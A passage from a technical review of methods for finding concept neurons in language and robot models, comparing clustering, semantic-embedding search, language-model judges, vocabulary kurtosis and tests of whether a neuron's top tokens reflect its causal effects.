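### How many groups?

The methods differ in who sets the number of groups and how a group gets its name. The table also includes *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sorted neurons and texts into matching groups at the same time.

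| Method | What it groups | What counts as similar | Who sets the number | Source of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Value vectors | Nearly the same direction | Researchers, by inspection | Top tokens |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Neurons | Equal response to a concept vector | Researchers | The concept chosen at the start |
| Shafran and colleagues | Neurons of one layer, with overlaps | Activity on the same tokens | Researchers, 100 to 400 | A language model's description |
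| Yu and colleagues | Neurons and texts | High activity on the same texts | Researchers, 5 to 20 | A language model's summary of texts |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons | Influence on the same predictions | The algorithm, at six levels of detail | A language model's description |

There is probably no correct number of groups. Yu and colleagues found a module for "algorithmic programming" in Qwen2.5-3B when they asked for ten groups. When they asked for 20, that module split into more specialised ones, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for system programming. Their general writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. All of these groups are reasonable, and the choice depends on how much detail a person needs. Even with 20 groups, each has roughly 20,000 neurons on average, which is far too many for someone who wants a few feature neurons.

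Shafran and colleagues found that features usually matched their descriptions better as the number of groups, k, increased, but matched them worse in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer.

A practical task can determine how many clusters to use, or show that the number doesn't matter. Geva and colleagues also used clusters to decide when WikiLM could skip its remaining layers. They compared the clusters active on a new input with those active when the model had settled on its prediction in earlier examples. This saved 20% of the computation with 94.1% accuracy. They used only 200 clusters and report that other numbers worked about as well. For reading the clusters, they preferred 10,000, without saying what made that number look best. A person's judgement therefore determined how finely the algorithm divided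 the clusters.

Shilov and colleagues ran their algorithm at six levels of detail and pooled the results. No single level explained more than 5.7% of new cases, but together they explained 10.3%. This suggests that different behaviours involve groups of very different sizes, and that any one level will miss many of them.

### Is a tight cluster interpretable?

If two value vectors of length 1 have a cosine distance of D, their difference has length √(2D), so their scores for any token differ by at most √(2D) times the length of that token's output vector. At a distance of 0.01, √(2D) is 0.14, so the two neurons will usually have very similar top tokens. At 0.35, it is 0.84, and their top tokens could be quite different.

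A tight cluster of value vectors is therefore about as readable as any one of its members. If one neuron clearly promotes words for breakfast, its close neighbours probably do too. Neurons whose top tokens are a jumble will have neighbours with much the same jumble. For example, GPT-2's clusters for rare words are homogeneous and seem to have a function, but their top tokens don't name a concept. Geva and colleagues don't report how many of the 10,000 clusters made sense to a reader, so we can't tell whether clusters are interpretable more often than single neurons.

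Grouping neurons by activity doesn't guarantee even this, because neurons can work together while promoting different things. A group may still have a clear function, as the six "an" neurons do, but the function is often not a concept in the everyday sense. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify their communities, which put 42.3% under common phrases such as "make up", 19.5% under suppressing particular tokens, and only 9.0% under topics such as football. They warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

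Grouping may also matter less when the individual parts are easier to interpret. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces that need not correspond to neurons. They developed a way to cluster the pieces but rarely used it, because most were interpretable on their own.

Clustering by weights is most useful for finding feature neurons after a person has found one good neuron. Neurons with similar weights are likely to promote the same tokens, and the algorithm can find them in any layer. Geva and colleagues expanded their sets of neurons for praise and criticism this way. With a group based on activity, a person would still have to read each neuron's top tokens to find out which neurons, if any, stand for the concept.

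## How does automatic search find the neurons for a chosen concept?

An automatic search can start from a word, whereas Geva and colleagues needed one good neuron before they could use clustering to find similar ones. Given the word "up", for example, the algorithm returns neurons whose top tokens are close in meaning to "up". Häon and colleagues used this kind of search on OpenVLA, and Babu and colleagues later adapted it.

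These searches turn each neuron's top tokens into a single vector, the semantic embedding, and compare it with the vector for the word. Unlike a keyword count, they don't depend on exact matches.

### Turning top tokens into one vector

Häon and colleagues begin with each neuron's top five tokens. The semantic embedding s is a weighted average of those tokens' vectors in the output matrix, u₁ … u₅:

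s = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + p₄u₄ + p₅u₅

The weights p₁ … p₅ come from applying softmax to the five scores l₁ … l₅, so higher-scoring tokens count for more:

pⱼ = exp(lⱼ) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l₅))

The toy model from earlier has only four tokens, so we can use the top three instead of the top five. The value vector (2, 1) gives "up" a score of 2.1, "Up" 2.0 and "left" 1. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 45%, 40% and 15%, and the semantic embedding is

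0.45 × (1, 0.1) + 0.40 × (0.9, 0.2) + 0.15 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.81, 0.27)

The search then computes the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between this vector and the vector for "up". A higher number means a closer match. Here it is 0.97, so a search for "up" would rank the neuron highly. The table also shows two other neurons.

| Value vector | Top three tokens and their weights | Semantic embedding | Similarity to "up" | Similarity to "left" |
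|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | up 45%, Up 40%, left 15% | (0.81, 0.27) | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1.5) | left 41%, Up 30%, up 29% | (0.56, 0.50) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| (1, 3) | left 71%, Up 16%, up 13% | (0.27, 0.76) | 0.43 | 0.94 |

The main advantage over counting keywords is that the search can also match related words, because they often have similar output vectors. If a neuron promotes "slow" and several synonyms, its semantic embedding should be close to the vector for "slow". Translations may also match if the model gives them similar vectors.

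Semantic embeddings also differ from the value vectors that Geva and colleagues clustered. Two neurons with the same top tokens and similar scores have nearly the same semantic embedding, even if their value vectors differ in other ways. But the length of a value vector matters, because a longer vector produces larger scores and softmax then puts more weight on the top token. If we shrink (2, 1) to a tenth of its length, the top tokens stay the same, but their weights become almost equal and the similarity to "up" falls from 0.97 to 0.89.

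### What the average hides

The neuron with value vector (1, 1.5) has "left" as its top token, followed closely by "Up" and "up". A person reading this list would see two directions and probably wouldn't label the neuron "up". But its semantic embedding has a similarity of 0.81 to "up", high enough to look like a reasonable match.

It is even closer to "up" than to "left". The two spellings of "up" together have 59% of the weight, so they outweigh the single token the neuron promotes most. As with keyword counts, words with many spelling variants have an advantage. If we compared the value vector itself with the two words, "left" would come first, at 0.83 against 0.63 for "up".

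The problem isn't limited to spelling. Suppose half of a neuron's weight is on tokens for "up" and half on tokens for something unrelated, with vectors of the same length at right angles to those for "up". The neuron's similarity to "up" is then 0.71. A neuron that consistently promotes a related idea, such as "rising", could have the same similarity. This similarity alone therefore can't distinguish a neuron with two meanings from a neuron with one slightly different meaning, although anyone who read their token lists could.

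### Neighbours are not clusters

After making the semantic embeddings, Häon and colleagues group the neurons by what they call kNN clustering, with k set to 10, 20 or 40. They use cuML, a software library that runs on graphics processors. A kNN query returns the k closest items to each point, according to the library's documentation, RAPIDS's *NearestNeighbors*, but kNN by itself doesn't divide the points into separate clusters.

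An example in scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors*, the guide to another software library, shows the difference. Three of its points are P = (−1, −1), Q = (−2, −1) and R = (−3, −2). If each point's list contains itself and its nearest neighbour, the lists are:

| Point | Neighbour list |
|---|---|
| P | P, Q |
| Q | Q, P |
| R | R, Q |

Q is in all three lists, while R is only in its own. R's nearest neighbour is Q, but Q's nearest neighbour is P. Getting separate clusters from these lists requires another rule, such as joining any points linked through a chain of neighbours. Some clustering methods, including DBSCAN and spectral clustering, start from neighbour lists and then apply their own rules.

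Häon and colleagues don't say how they turned neighbour lists into clusters. The simplest interpretation is that each neuron's list served as a cluster, which would give 352,255 overlapping clusters, one for each neuron in OpenVLA. Their published "up" group for k = 10 supports this, since it has exactly ten neurons, while clustering algorithms that divide the data usually produce groups of different sizes.

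On this interpretation, people choose how many neurons the search will return before it begins. With k = 40, the search returns 40 neurons whether the model has five good "up" neurons or 500. In the toy model, a search for the two neurons closest to "up" would return (2, 1) and the mixed neuron (1, 1.5), because no other neuron is closer.

Other automatic rules, such as the one-match-in-20 rule of Makowski and colleagues, let the number of selected neurons vary, and it can become very large. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) matched the feed-forward neurons of PaliGemma with five groups of words. In layer 17, it assigned 6,606 of the 16,384 neurons to motion verbs such as "pick" and "push", and the five groups together account for about 97% of the layer. In the last layer of another robot model, based on Llama 2, 7,245 of 11,008 neurons matched "in" and 6,727 matched "on". These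 counts add up to more than the layer's total, so at least 2,964 neurons matched both. Selecting only a few feature neurons would require a much stricter rule.

### Choosing the group closest to a word

Häon and colleagues next average the semantic embeddings in each group to get its centroid. They look up the concept word in the output matrix, compare its vector with every centroid, and choose the group whose centroid is most similar. For "up", the lists for most of the ten neurons they show are largely variants of "up", though a few contain other words or fragments.

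A centroid can match a word better than any neuron in its group does, because averaging cancels out differences between the neurons. For example, if two neurons have semantic embeddings of (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.4), their similarities to "up" are 0.90 and 0.89. Their centroid is (1, 0.1), which is the vector for "up", so the group gets a perfect score of 1. Averaging neurons can therefore hide differences within a group, just as averaging tokens can hide a neuron's second meaning. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes nearby neurons share a meaning, and they warn that one cluster may combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

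A simpler method would skip the groups and take the k neurons closest to the word. This requires 352,255 comparisons per word, while finding every neuron's neighbours by checking all pairs requires about 62 billion. Grouping could be worth the extra computation if it filters out neurons that resemble "up" by accident, since these are less likely to have nine neighbours that also resemble it. But it could also exclude a good neuron that has few close neighbours. Häon and colleagues don't compare the two methods. They also used hand-picked neurons for "fast" and "slow" and automatic search for "up", so their experiments don't show whether manual or automatic selection works better for the same concept.

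### Several words, then a human reader

Babu and colleagues do search for neurons directly. Their method, CTRL-STEER, adjusts how strongly it activates the chosen neurons while the robot moves. They search across all of OpenVLA's feed-forward layers for the five neurons closest to each of six seed words ("up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward"). A person then narrows the resulting candidates, at most 30, to ten, as described earlier.

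They also calculate the semantic embeddings from the top 20 tokens instead of five, and take the tokens' vectors from the model's text encoder instead of its output matrix. Each token's weight is its probability over the whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the 20 weights add up to less than one. This makes the semantic embedding shorter without changing its direction, so it doesn't affect the cosine similarity.

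Häon and colleagues looked for neurons that stand for one direction. Babu and colleagues used six seed words because they wanted neurons for motion in general, to control both the height and the speed of a robot arm. None of the six words refers to speed, and they include opposites. If a controller activates neurons for "up" and "down" equally, their effects should partly cancel out. One of the two controllers in CTRL-STEER avoids this by choosing a separate strength for each neuron, but the other uses the same strength for all ten.

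Babu and colleagues have a person check the neurons because neurons are often polysemantic. A high similarity doesn't rule this out, as the toy neuron (1, 1.5) shows. Someone who reads its top tokens can see both meanings, while the search has already combined them into one vector. At the 8.5 minutes per neuron that annotators took in the GPT-2 survey, checking 30 candidates from an automatic search would take about four hours, compared with about 50,000 hours for all of OpenVLA's neurons.

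However, the reader can only remove neurons the search found. If a good "up" neuron ranked sixth for "up" and wasn't in the top five for any other seed word, nobody would read its tokens. Babu and colleagues also don't say how many candidates they rejected for mixed meanings and how many they dropped just to get down to ten, so it's hard to tell how often the automatic step went wrong.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that could automate the separation of a neuron's meanings. ROTATE starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors, such as its value vector, and searches for a similar vector whose scores are concentrated in a few tokens. It then masks those tokens and searches for another vector. The experiments repeat this 50 times for each weight vector. The vectors it finds are called "vocabulary channels",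 and each has its own top tokens. If ROTATE worked well on a neuron for both "up" and "left", a search could find a separate channel for each meaning.

Running ROTATE could be practical as a second step, because the value vectors of 30 candidates would take 1,500 rounds, compared with nearly 18 million for all the neurons in OpenVLA. But Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on language models, and nobody has shown that it can replace the human reader in CTRL-STEER. Finding the channels also doesn't separate a neuron's effects. If a controller raises the activation of a neuron with channels for "up" and "left", the neuron still adds its entire value vector, which includes both. To steer only toward "up", a person would have to reject the neuron or add only its "up" channel to the residual stream.

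### The choices that people still make

Both searches depend on settings that people chose before any algorithm ran.

| Setting | Häon and colleagues | Babu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concept words | One, "up" | Six directions |
| Top tokens per neuron | 5 | 20 |
| k | 10, 20 or 40 | 5 for each word |
| Layers searched | First half, second half, or all | All |
| Final choice | Group with the closest centroid | Ten neurons, after reading |

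The concept words "up", "upward" and "high" have different vectors, so they may lead to different neurons even when a person means the same thing by all three. A word with several meanings, such as "right", has only one vector in the output matrix, so a person can't specify which meaning they want. Opposites tend to appear in similar sentences, so their vectors may be similar, which can also cause confusion.

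**Number of tokens.** A short list can miss a second meaning that begins further down. Suppose a neuron's top five tokens are all variants of "up" and the next 15 are all about cooking. With five tokens, its similarity to "up" is close to 1. With 20 equally weighted tokens, it falls to about 0.32, if the vectors for cooking are at right angles to those for "up" and have the same length. The same neuron could therefore rank near the top in one search and far down in the other. If the 15 tokens are also unrelated to each other, the similarity falls only to 0.79, because their vectors point in many directions and partly average out. In a longer list, a consistent second meaning therefore lowers the similarity much more than scattered noise does. The effect is smaller when the first few tokens have much higher scores than the rest.

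**The value of k.** A small k can leave out good neurons, and a large one adds weaker matches. Similarly, when neighbours are used to classify data, a larger k reduces the effect of noise but blurs the boundaries between classes, and the best value depends heavily on the data, according to the scikit-learn guide. In the method of Häon and colleagues, k can also change which group is selected. A tight set of ten "up" neurons may have the best centroid at k = 10, but at k = 40 its average includes 30 more neurons, and a group around a different neuron may have a better one. The neurons selected at k = 40 therefore don't necessarily include those selected at k = 10. With a direct search like that of Babu and colleagues, raising k only adds neurons to the list for each word.

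**Depth range.** To compare early and late layers, Häon and colleagues searched the first half of the model, the second half, and the whole model separately. Each search returns a group of neurons, even when the layers searched contain no good match. The best "up" group in the first half could have been a much poorer match than many groups in the second, but the researchers don't report the similarities that would show whether it was. They found that the early neurons moved the robot arm much less, which may have been due to poorer matches as well as depth.

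Some evidence suggests that good matches are more common in later layers. Babu and colleagues searched every layer and found that most of the neurons they selected were in the second half. Nine of the ten neurons in the "up" group that Häon and colleagues found in the full model are also in the second half, judging by their index numbers. Avrahamy and colleagues tested middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B because the residual stream there is most closely aligned with the output matrix. In earlier layers of such a model, a neuron's top tokens may be a less reliable guide to its meaning. Searching all layers doesn't correct for this, because the algorithm treats the top tokens of early and late neurons as equally informative.

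## Can a score or a language model replace the human reader?

Researchers can have a language model read a neuron's list of top tokens instead of averaging the tokens into a semantic embedding. The model can read far more lists than a person can. Calculating a score directly from the vocabulary projection is even faster because it skips the reading.

### Asking GPT-4 about each neuron

Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, looked for neurons that help Llama 2 7B solve arithmetic word problems. They chose seven concepts, including addition, division and logical connectors such as "therefore", and used GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old, to decide which neurons promote each one. Their procedure has three steps:

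1. Run Llama on 20 word problems. For each token it generates, record the most strongly activated neurons in every layer.
2. Write a short list of seed tokens for the concept, such as "add", "addition", "+", "sum" and "plus" for addition. Keep the recorded neurons that have at least two of these among their top 20 tokens.
3. Give GPT-4 the top 20 tokens of each remaining neuron and ask whether the neuron promotes the concept. GPT-4 has to answer yes or no and explain why.

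Rai and Yao report that asking GPT-4 for an explanation made its answers more precise. The seed tokens narrowed the search to about 1,300 questions, and GPT-4 picked out 113 neurons. More than half were for logical connectors, and only two each for subtraction and division. The same procedure found 112 neurons in Llama 3 8B.

Rai and Yao checked the Llama 2 results by hand and had no objections. This is some evidence that GPT-4's choices were reasonable, but the wording of the question matters. One neuron GPT-4 accepted for addition has the top tokens "+", "&", "and", "plus" and "AND", along with Chinese, Korean and Japanese words for "and". Yes is a reasonable answer if the question is whether this neuron promotes addition, but someone who read the list without a concept in mind would probably call it an "and" neuron. Another addition neuron promotes "minus" as well as "plus".

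A graded answer would make such cases easier to spot. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model judge that compares a list of top tokens with a concept's name and description and rates the match from 1 to 5. Lists that fit only partly get a 3, so a person could read those and leave the clear cases to the judge.

### What the manual check couldn't catch

Rai and Yao checked only the neurons that GPT-4 accepted. GPT-4 answered no to roughly 1,200 questions, and they don't report reading any of the lists it rejected. If 5% of those answers were wrong, GPT-4 missed about 60 neurons, more than half as many as it found, and the manual check would still have given the same result.

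The steps before GPT-4 was involved may have rejected other good neurons. The seed tokens miss neurons that promote only other words for the concept, such as "adding", "increment" and "total". The procedure also excludes neurons that never fired strongly on the 20 word problems. To estimate how many good neurons it misses, someone would have to read a random sample of the rejected neurons from each step.

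Rai and Yao also added random noise to the value vectors of the chosen neurons. Llama 2's accuracy on word problems fell from 16.8% to 4.5%, but only to 11.4% when they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The chosen neurons therefore seem to matter as a group, though probably less than this comparison suggests. A neuron's activation multiplies the noise as well as the value vector, and the chosen neurons had an average activation of about 2.5, against 1.2 for the random ones. The same noise would therefore do more damage in the chosen neurons, whatever they represented. The test was no use in Llama 3 8B, because noise in just 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45% to less than 2%.

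### Comparing language models with people

Later researchers have compared language models with human readers directly, though on slightly different tasks. The closest comparison is in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which studies attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. For each head, GPT-4o received 30 tokens and, for each token, the five tokens that the head most strongly maps it to. It had to describe a pattern or answer that there was none. According to a human study, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. It reliably detected the patterns that people could see, which suggests that most of its mistakes were reports of patterns that people couldn't see.

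This type of mistake is a serious problem when good neurons are rare. Suppose 10 neurons out of 1,000 represent a concept, and the judge accepts all 10 but also accepts 20% of the rest. The accepted set then contains 10 good neurons and 198 bad ones. A filter like Rai and Yao's seed tokens helps because it removes most of the bad candidates first, though it also removes some good ones.

Agreement tends to be higher when judges check a description than when they have to find a pattern. In *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), language models judged whether 100 short descriptions matched the concept labels given to attention heads in CLIP, a model that links images and text. Their agreement with a human judge had a kappa above 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the only human judge was one of the paper's authors.

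Avrahamy and colleagues had three graduate students each do 50 examples of two tasks. One task was to pick which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron had fired on a piece of text. On a measure of agreement with the other annotators, a small Gemini model scored 0.89 and the students averaged 0.81. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three annotators predicted when SAE features would activate. Their answers matched 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably the better guide, because a match rate can be high when one answer is usually right.

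A model's scores can also rank neurons by interpretability much as human scores do, but be higher or lower overall. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave people and language models the same task of spotting the text that didn't belong with the others. Across 56 SAE features, the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.85, but the human scores were higher for most features. A cut-off that suits human scores could therefore exclude many good neurons when applied to a model's scores.

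*LatentLens* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether short lists of text matched part of an image, and found it more reliable with single words than with full sentences, where it more often made associations that may not have been there. This is encouraging for using a language model to judge top tokens in particular.

None of these studies had people and a language model read the top tokens of the same neurons. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4 did for Rai and Yao, but we don't know how many neurons they would miss.

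### Using GPT-4 as a first filter

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used GPT-4 to narrow down the candidate neurons and made the final choice themselves. To test whether methods for making a model forget something remove the knowledge from its weights, they needed neurons whose value vectors each stand for one specific concept. They call these vectors "concept vectors". They searched two open models, OLMo 7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which each have about 352,000 neurons.

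They first averaged each neuron's scores over the whole vocabulary and used this average to drop 30% of the neurons in each layer. GPT-4 then rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each remaining neuron's top 200 tokens centred on a specialised topic. The researchers read the lists that scored above 0.85 and kept the neurons with a clear pattern for a concrete concept. This left 130 neurons in Llama and 245 in OLMo, for concepts such as Harry Potter, Netflix and the Olympic Games.

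The first step is hard to justify. Hong and colleagues treat a neuron's average score across tokens as a sign of how strongly it promotes a concept. But softmax gives the same probabilities if every token's score rises by the same amount, so a neuron could have a high average and no effect on them. A neuron that greatly raises the scores of 20 tokens and leaves the other 32,000 unchanged would have an average close to zero. This step may therefore have removed some good neurons before GPT-4 could rate them.

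Hong and colleagues last tested each neuron's effect. They added noise to one value vector at a time, then asked the model ten questions about that vector's concept and others about five different concepts. They kept a neuron only if the answers about its own concept changed clearly more than the others. The test removed 25 neurons in Llama, leaving 105, and 65 in OLMo, leaving 180. So nearly a quarter of the neurons that both GPT-4 and human readers had approved didn't have the expected effect. Some of the labels may have been wrong, or other neurons may have compensated for the noise.

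Hong and colleagues point out that their set is incomplete. They used only middle and upper layers, because concepts in early layers were usually broad (Italian culture) or grammatical (plural verbs). They also told GPT-4 to look for specialised topics rather than common knowledge, so a good neuron for "up" or "slow" might have got a low rating.

### Vocabulary kurtosis

Some scores measure how well a neuron fits a particular concept, such as toxicity. Vocabulary kurtosis doesn't need a concept. It measures how far a few extreme tokens stand out from the rest of a neuron's vocabulary scores. If z is a token's score, μ is the average over the vocabulary and σ is the standard deviation, then

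kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives extreme scores a very large weight. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of normally distributed scores zero.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and neuron A gives "dog" a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. "Dog" is three standard deviations above the average, so it contributes 3⁴ = 81. The other nine tokens are each a third of a standard deviation below the average and contribute about 0.01 each. The average of these ten contributions is about 8.1, and subtracting 3 gives 5.1. The table compares neuron A with four others.

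| Neuron | Scores | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for "dog", 0 for the other nine | 5.1 |
| B | −10 for "dog", 0 for the other nine | 5.1 |
| C | 10 for "dog" and "puppy", 0 for the other eight | 0.25 |
| D | 10 for "dog" and "invoice", 0 for the other eight | 0.25 |
| E | 10 for five tokens, 0 for the other five | −2 |

Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, and their ROTATE method searches for vectors with high kurtosis. To test this idea, they compared Hong and colleagues' concept vectors with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. During OLMo 2's training, kurtosis began near zero and rose sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learns.

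This is a strong association, but it doesn't make kurtosis a good selector by itself. The Llama concept vectors are in layers 12 to 27, which have about 176,000 neurons. Keeping the top 10% by kurtosis would leave about 17,600 neurons, of which only about 53 would be known concept vectors. Some of the others may be good neurons that Hong and colleagues missed, but someone would still have to read them. The cut-off would also exclude about half of the known concept vectors, even though they were a favourable test, because GPT-4 and the researchers chose them for having top tokens that focus tightly on one topic.

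### Why high kurtosis doesn't guarantee a concept

The formula uses only the scores, not the tokens they belong to. That is why neurons C and D in the table have the same kurtosis, although "dog" and "puppy" are obviously related and "dog" and "invoice" aren't. Kurtosis also favours neurons that promote a single token. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one high score among zeros gives a kurtosis of about 32,000, while 20 equally high scores give about 1,600.

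Neurons A and B show that kurtosis doesn't distinguish promoting a token from suppressing it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separated the two with skewness, which uses the third power instead of the fourth. Skewness is positive when the extreme scores are high and negative when they are low. In the 24-layer GPT-2, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common from about halfway through the model, but at the very end many more neurons suppress a set than promote one. Someone who selected neurons from the last layers by kurtosis alone could therefore pick a neuron associated with years, for example, that makes the model write fewer of them.

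Badly trained tokens, called "glitch tokens", can also produce a high kurtosis. Some tokens appear so rarely in training that their vectors have extreme lengths, which can give them extreme scores for no meaningful reason. Avrahamy and colleagues found that ROTATE kept converging on glitch tokens until they excluded the known ones.

A neuron with low kurtosis can still have a clear function. One GPT-2 neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't. A person could easily describe this, but the neuron affects most of the vocabulary, so no small group of tokens stands out. Another neuron, in the last layer, hardly changes any token's score relative to the others. It acts mainly through layer normalisation, which then shrinks all the scores and makes the model less certain of its prediction. A person who read its top tokens would miss this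 too.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also describes a score that does take the tokens into account. The researchers wrote several hundred rules, such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals", and calculated how much of the variation in a neuron's scores each rule explains. If "dog" and "puppy" are the only animals in the toy vocabulary, the rule "is an animal" explains 100% of the variation for neuron C and only 14% for neuron D. However, someone has to write a rule for every concept, which is easy for digits and capitals but much harder for topics. The researchers acknowledge that their rules missed many interpretable neurons.

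### Looking up a single token

Someone who already has a word in mind can look up which neurons give it the highest scores. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) did this for all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in under 10 seconds on one graphics card. He multiplied a weight vector from each neuron by the output matrix and turned the scores into probabilities with softmax. To find neurons for "dog", he divided the probability of "dog" by the average probability of the neuron's top 100 tokens, then looked for the neurons with the highest ratios. The top tokens of one neuron that stood out, in layer 26, also include "puppy" and words for "dog" in other languages.

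Davies used the "up-projection" weights, one of the two input vectors of a gated neuron (w_in in the earlier formula), rather than the value vectors that most of the methods so far use. The top tokens therefore indicate what the neuron responds to, not what it writes.

Davies tested what the neurons do by clamping them, which means holding a neuron's output at a fixed value while the model runs. Clamping the "dog" neuron at a high positive value raised the probability that "dog" follows "My favourite animal is" to above 90%, and clamping it at a strongly negative value reduced the probability to zero. Davies also clamped the same neuron in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which has extra training to act as an assistant. With the clamp, its answer to a question about its favourite animal was always dogs. Without the clamp, its answers also included elephants, cats and sloths.

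A last-layer neuron for "California" worked the other way round. When Davies clamped it at a strongly negative value, the probability that "California" follows "I live in" rose to nearly 100%. Davies calls this curious and doesn't explain the sign. It is probably because the neuron's input vector points towards "California" while its value vector points away from it. The lookup found a relevant neuron, but only the clamping test showed that a negative value promotes "California".

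Like the nearest-neighbour searches, the lookup always returns a best match, even if the match is poor. A search for "Dumbledore" returned a more general "wizard" neuron, and clamping it made the model generate text about wizards but not Dumbledore. The model did have a neuron specific to Sherlock Holmes. These few examples, all from one model, are too few to show how often the top match is right.

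Davies also compared the base model with the instruction-tuned version and found that 75.4% of neurons had the same top token in both. With 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, this can't be a coincidence, and it suggests that people can reuse much of a map made from the base model. But the figure doesn't measure how many concepts survived, because it includes neurons whose top token was meaningless in both versions and excludes those whose top token only changed from "dog" to "Dog".

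## Do a neuron's top tokens show what it does?

A person can read a neuron's top tokens, a search can average them into a semantic embedding, and a language model can judge them, but all three rely on the same list. If the list misrepresents the neuron, all three can agree and still be wrong. So even if an algorithm matches human readers, the list still has to be compared with what the neuron does when the model runs.

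A neuron responds to certain text, and it changes the scores of certain tokens. Its top tokens come from its value vector, so they should be a better guide to its effect than to what activates it. The evidence mostly supports this, but they are only a rough guide even to its effect.

### When a neuron responds to one thing and promotes another

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that responds mainly to text about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when they amplify it. Someone who read only the activating text might call it "business competition", while someone who read only the top tokens would call it "war". Together, the text and tokens suggest the more specific function of promoting "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The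 paper uses "feature" for both neurons and SAE features. Like a neuron, an SAE feature has a fixed output vector and therefore has top tokens, and much of the evidence on this question comes from SAE features.

Sometimes a feature's effect on the output is easy to describe but the text that activates it is not. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple theme, except that the next word is likely to concern reputation. Selecting features by a score based on activating text would probably exclude this one, although it could be useful for steering. Among the features tested, those with lower scores for activating text tended to have slightly higher scores for their effects.

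Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes with descriptions based on the text that activates it, using 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating text did. For another 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. One of these features responds to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the two. The researchers included only features whose descriptions had both passed accuracy tests, so the two probably agree less often for features in general.

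### Testing descriptions against behaviour

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of features against both what activates a feature and what the feature causes. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from different kinds of evidence, including the texts that most activate the feature, the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in its vocabulary projection, and both together.

In the input test, another language model used a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

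In the output test, the researchers clamped the feature at two positive and two negative values while the model continued three open-ended prompts such as "I think", which produced 12 short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random, then asked GPT-4o mini to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table shows some of the pass rates. The SAE features in it come from feed-forward layers.

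| What they described | Test | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Input | 85.6% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B | Input | 56.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B | Output | 49.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| SAE features, GPT-2 small | Input | 39.7% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| SAE features, GPT-2 small | Output | 34.0% | 38.3% | 38.1% |

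The 71.2% pass rate for neurons overstates how many descriptions are right. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so one of the two averages will nearly always be higher, and a useless description should pass about half the time. If right descriptions always passed and the rest passed half the time, a 71.2% pass rate would mean that about 42% were right. For activating text, the same calculation gives about 71%. The rates for SAE features are much lower partly because these features are usually inactive, and a description fails if its feature stays at zero on all ten sentences. The table therefore can't show whether neurons are easier to describe than SAE features.

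For neurons and most of the SAE features, the projection did better on the output test than activating text did. The advantage was about 7 percentage points for features of Gemma 2's residual stream (56.5% against 49.2%), but there was none for the Llama SAE features in the table. The best pass rates for features in feed-forward layers, including neurons, were only about 45% to 50%, much lower than we would expect if top tokens fully described what a neuron causes.

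The test itself probably accounts for some of the shortfall. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that it is noisy, and half the texts came from negative clamping values, which push the model away from the feature's top tokens. The descriptions also didn't distinguish promoted tokens from suppressed ones.

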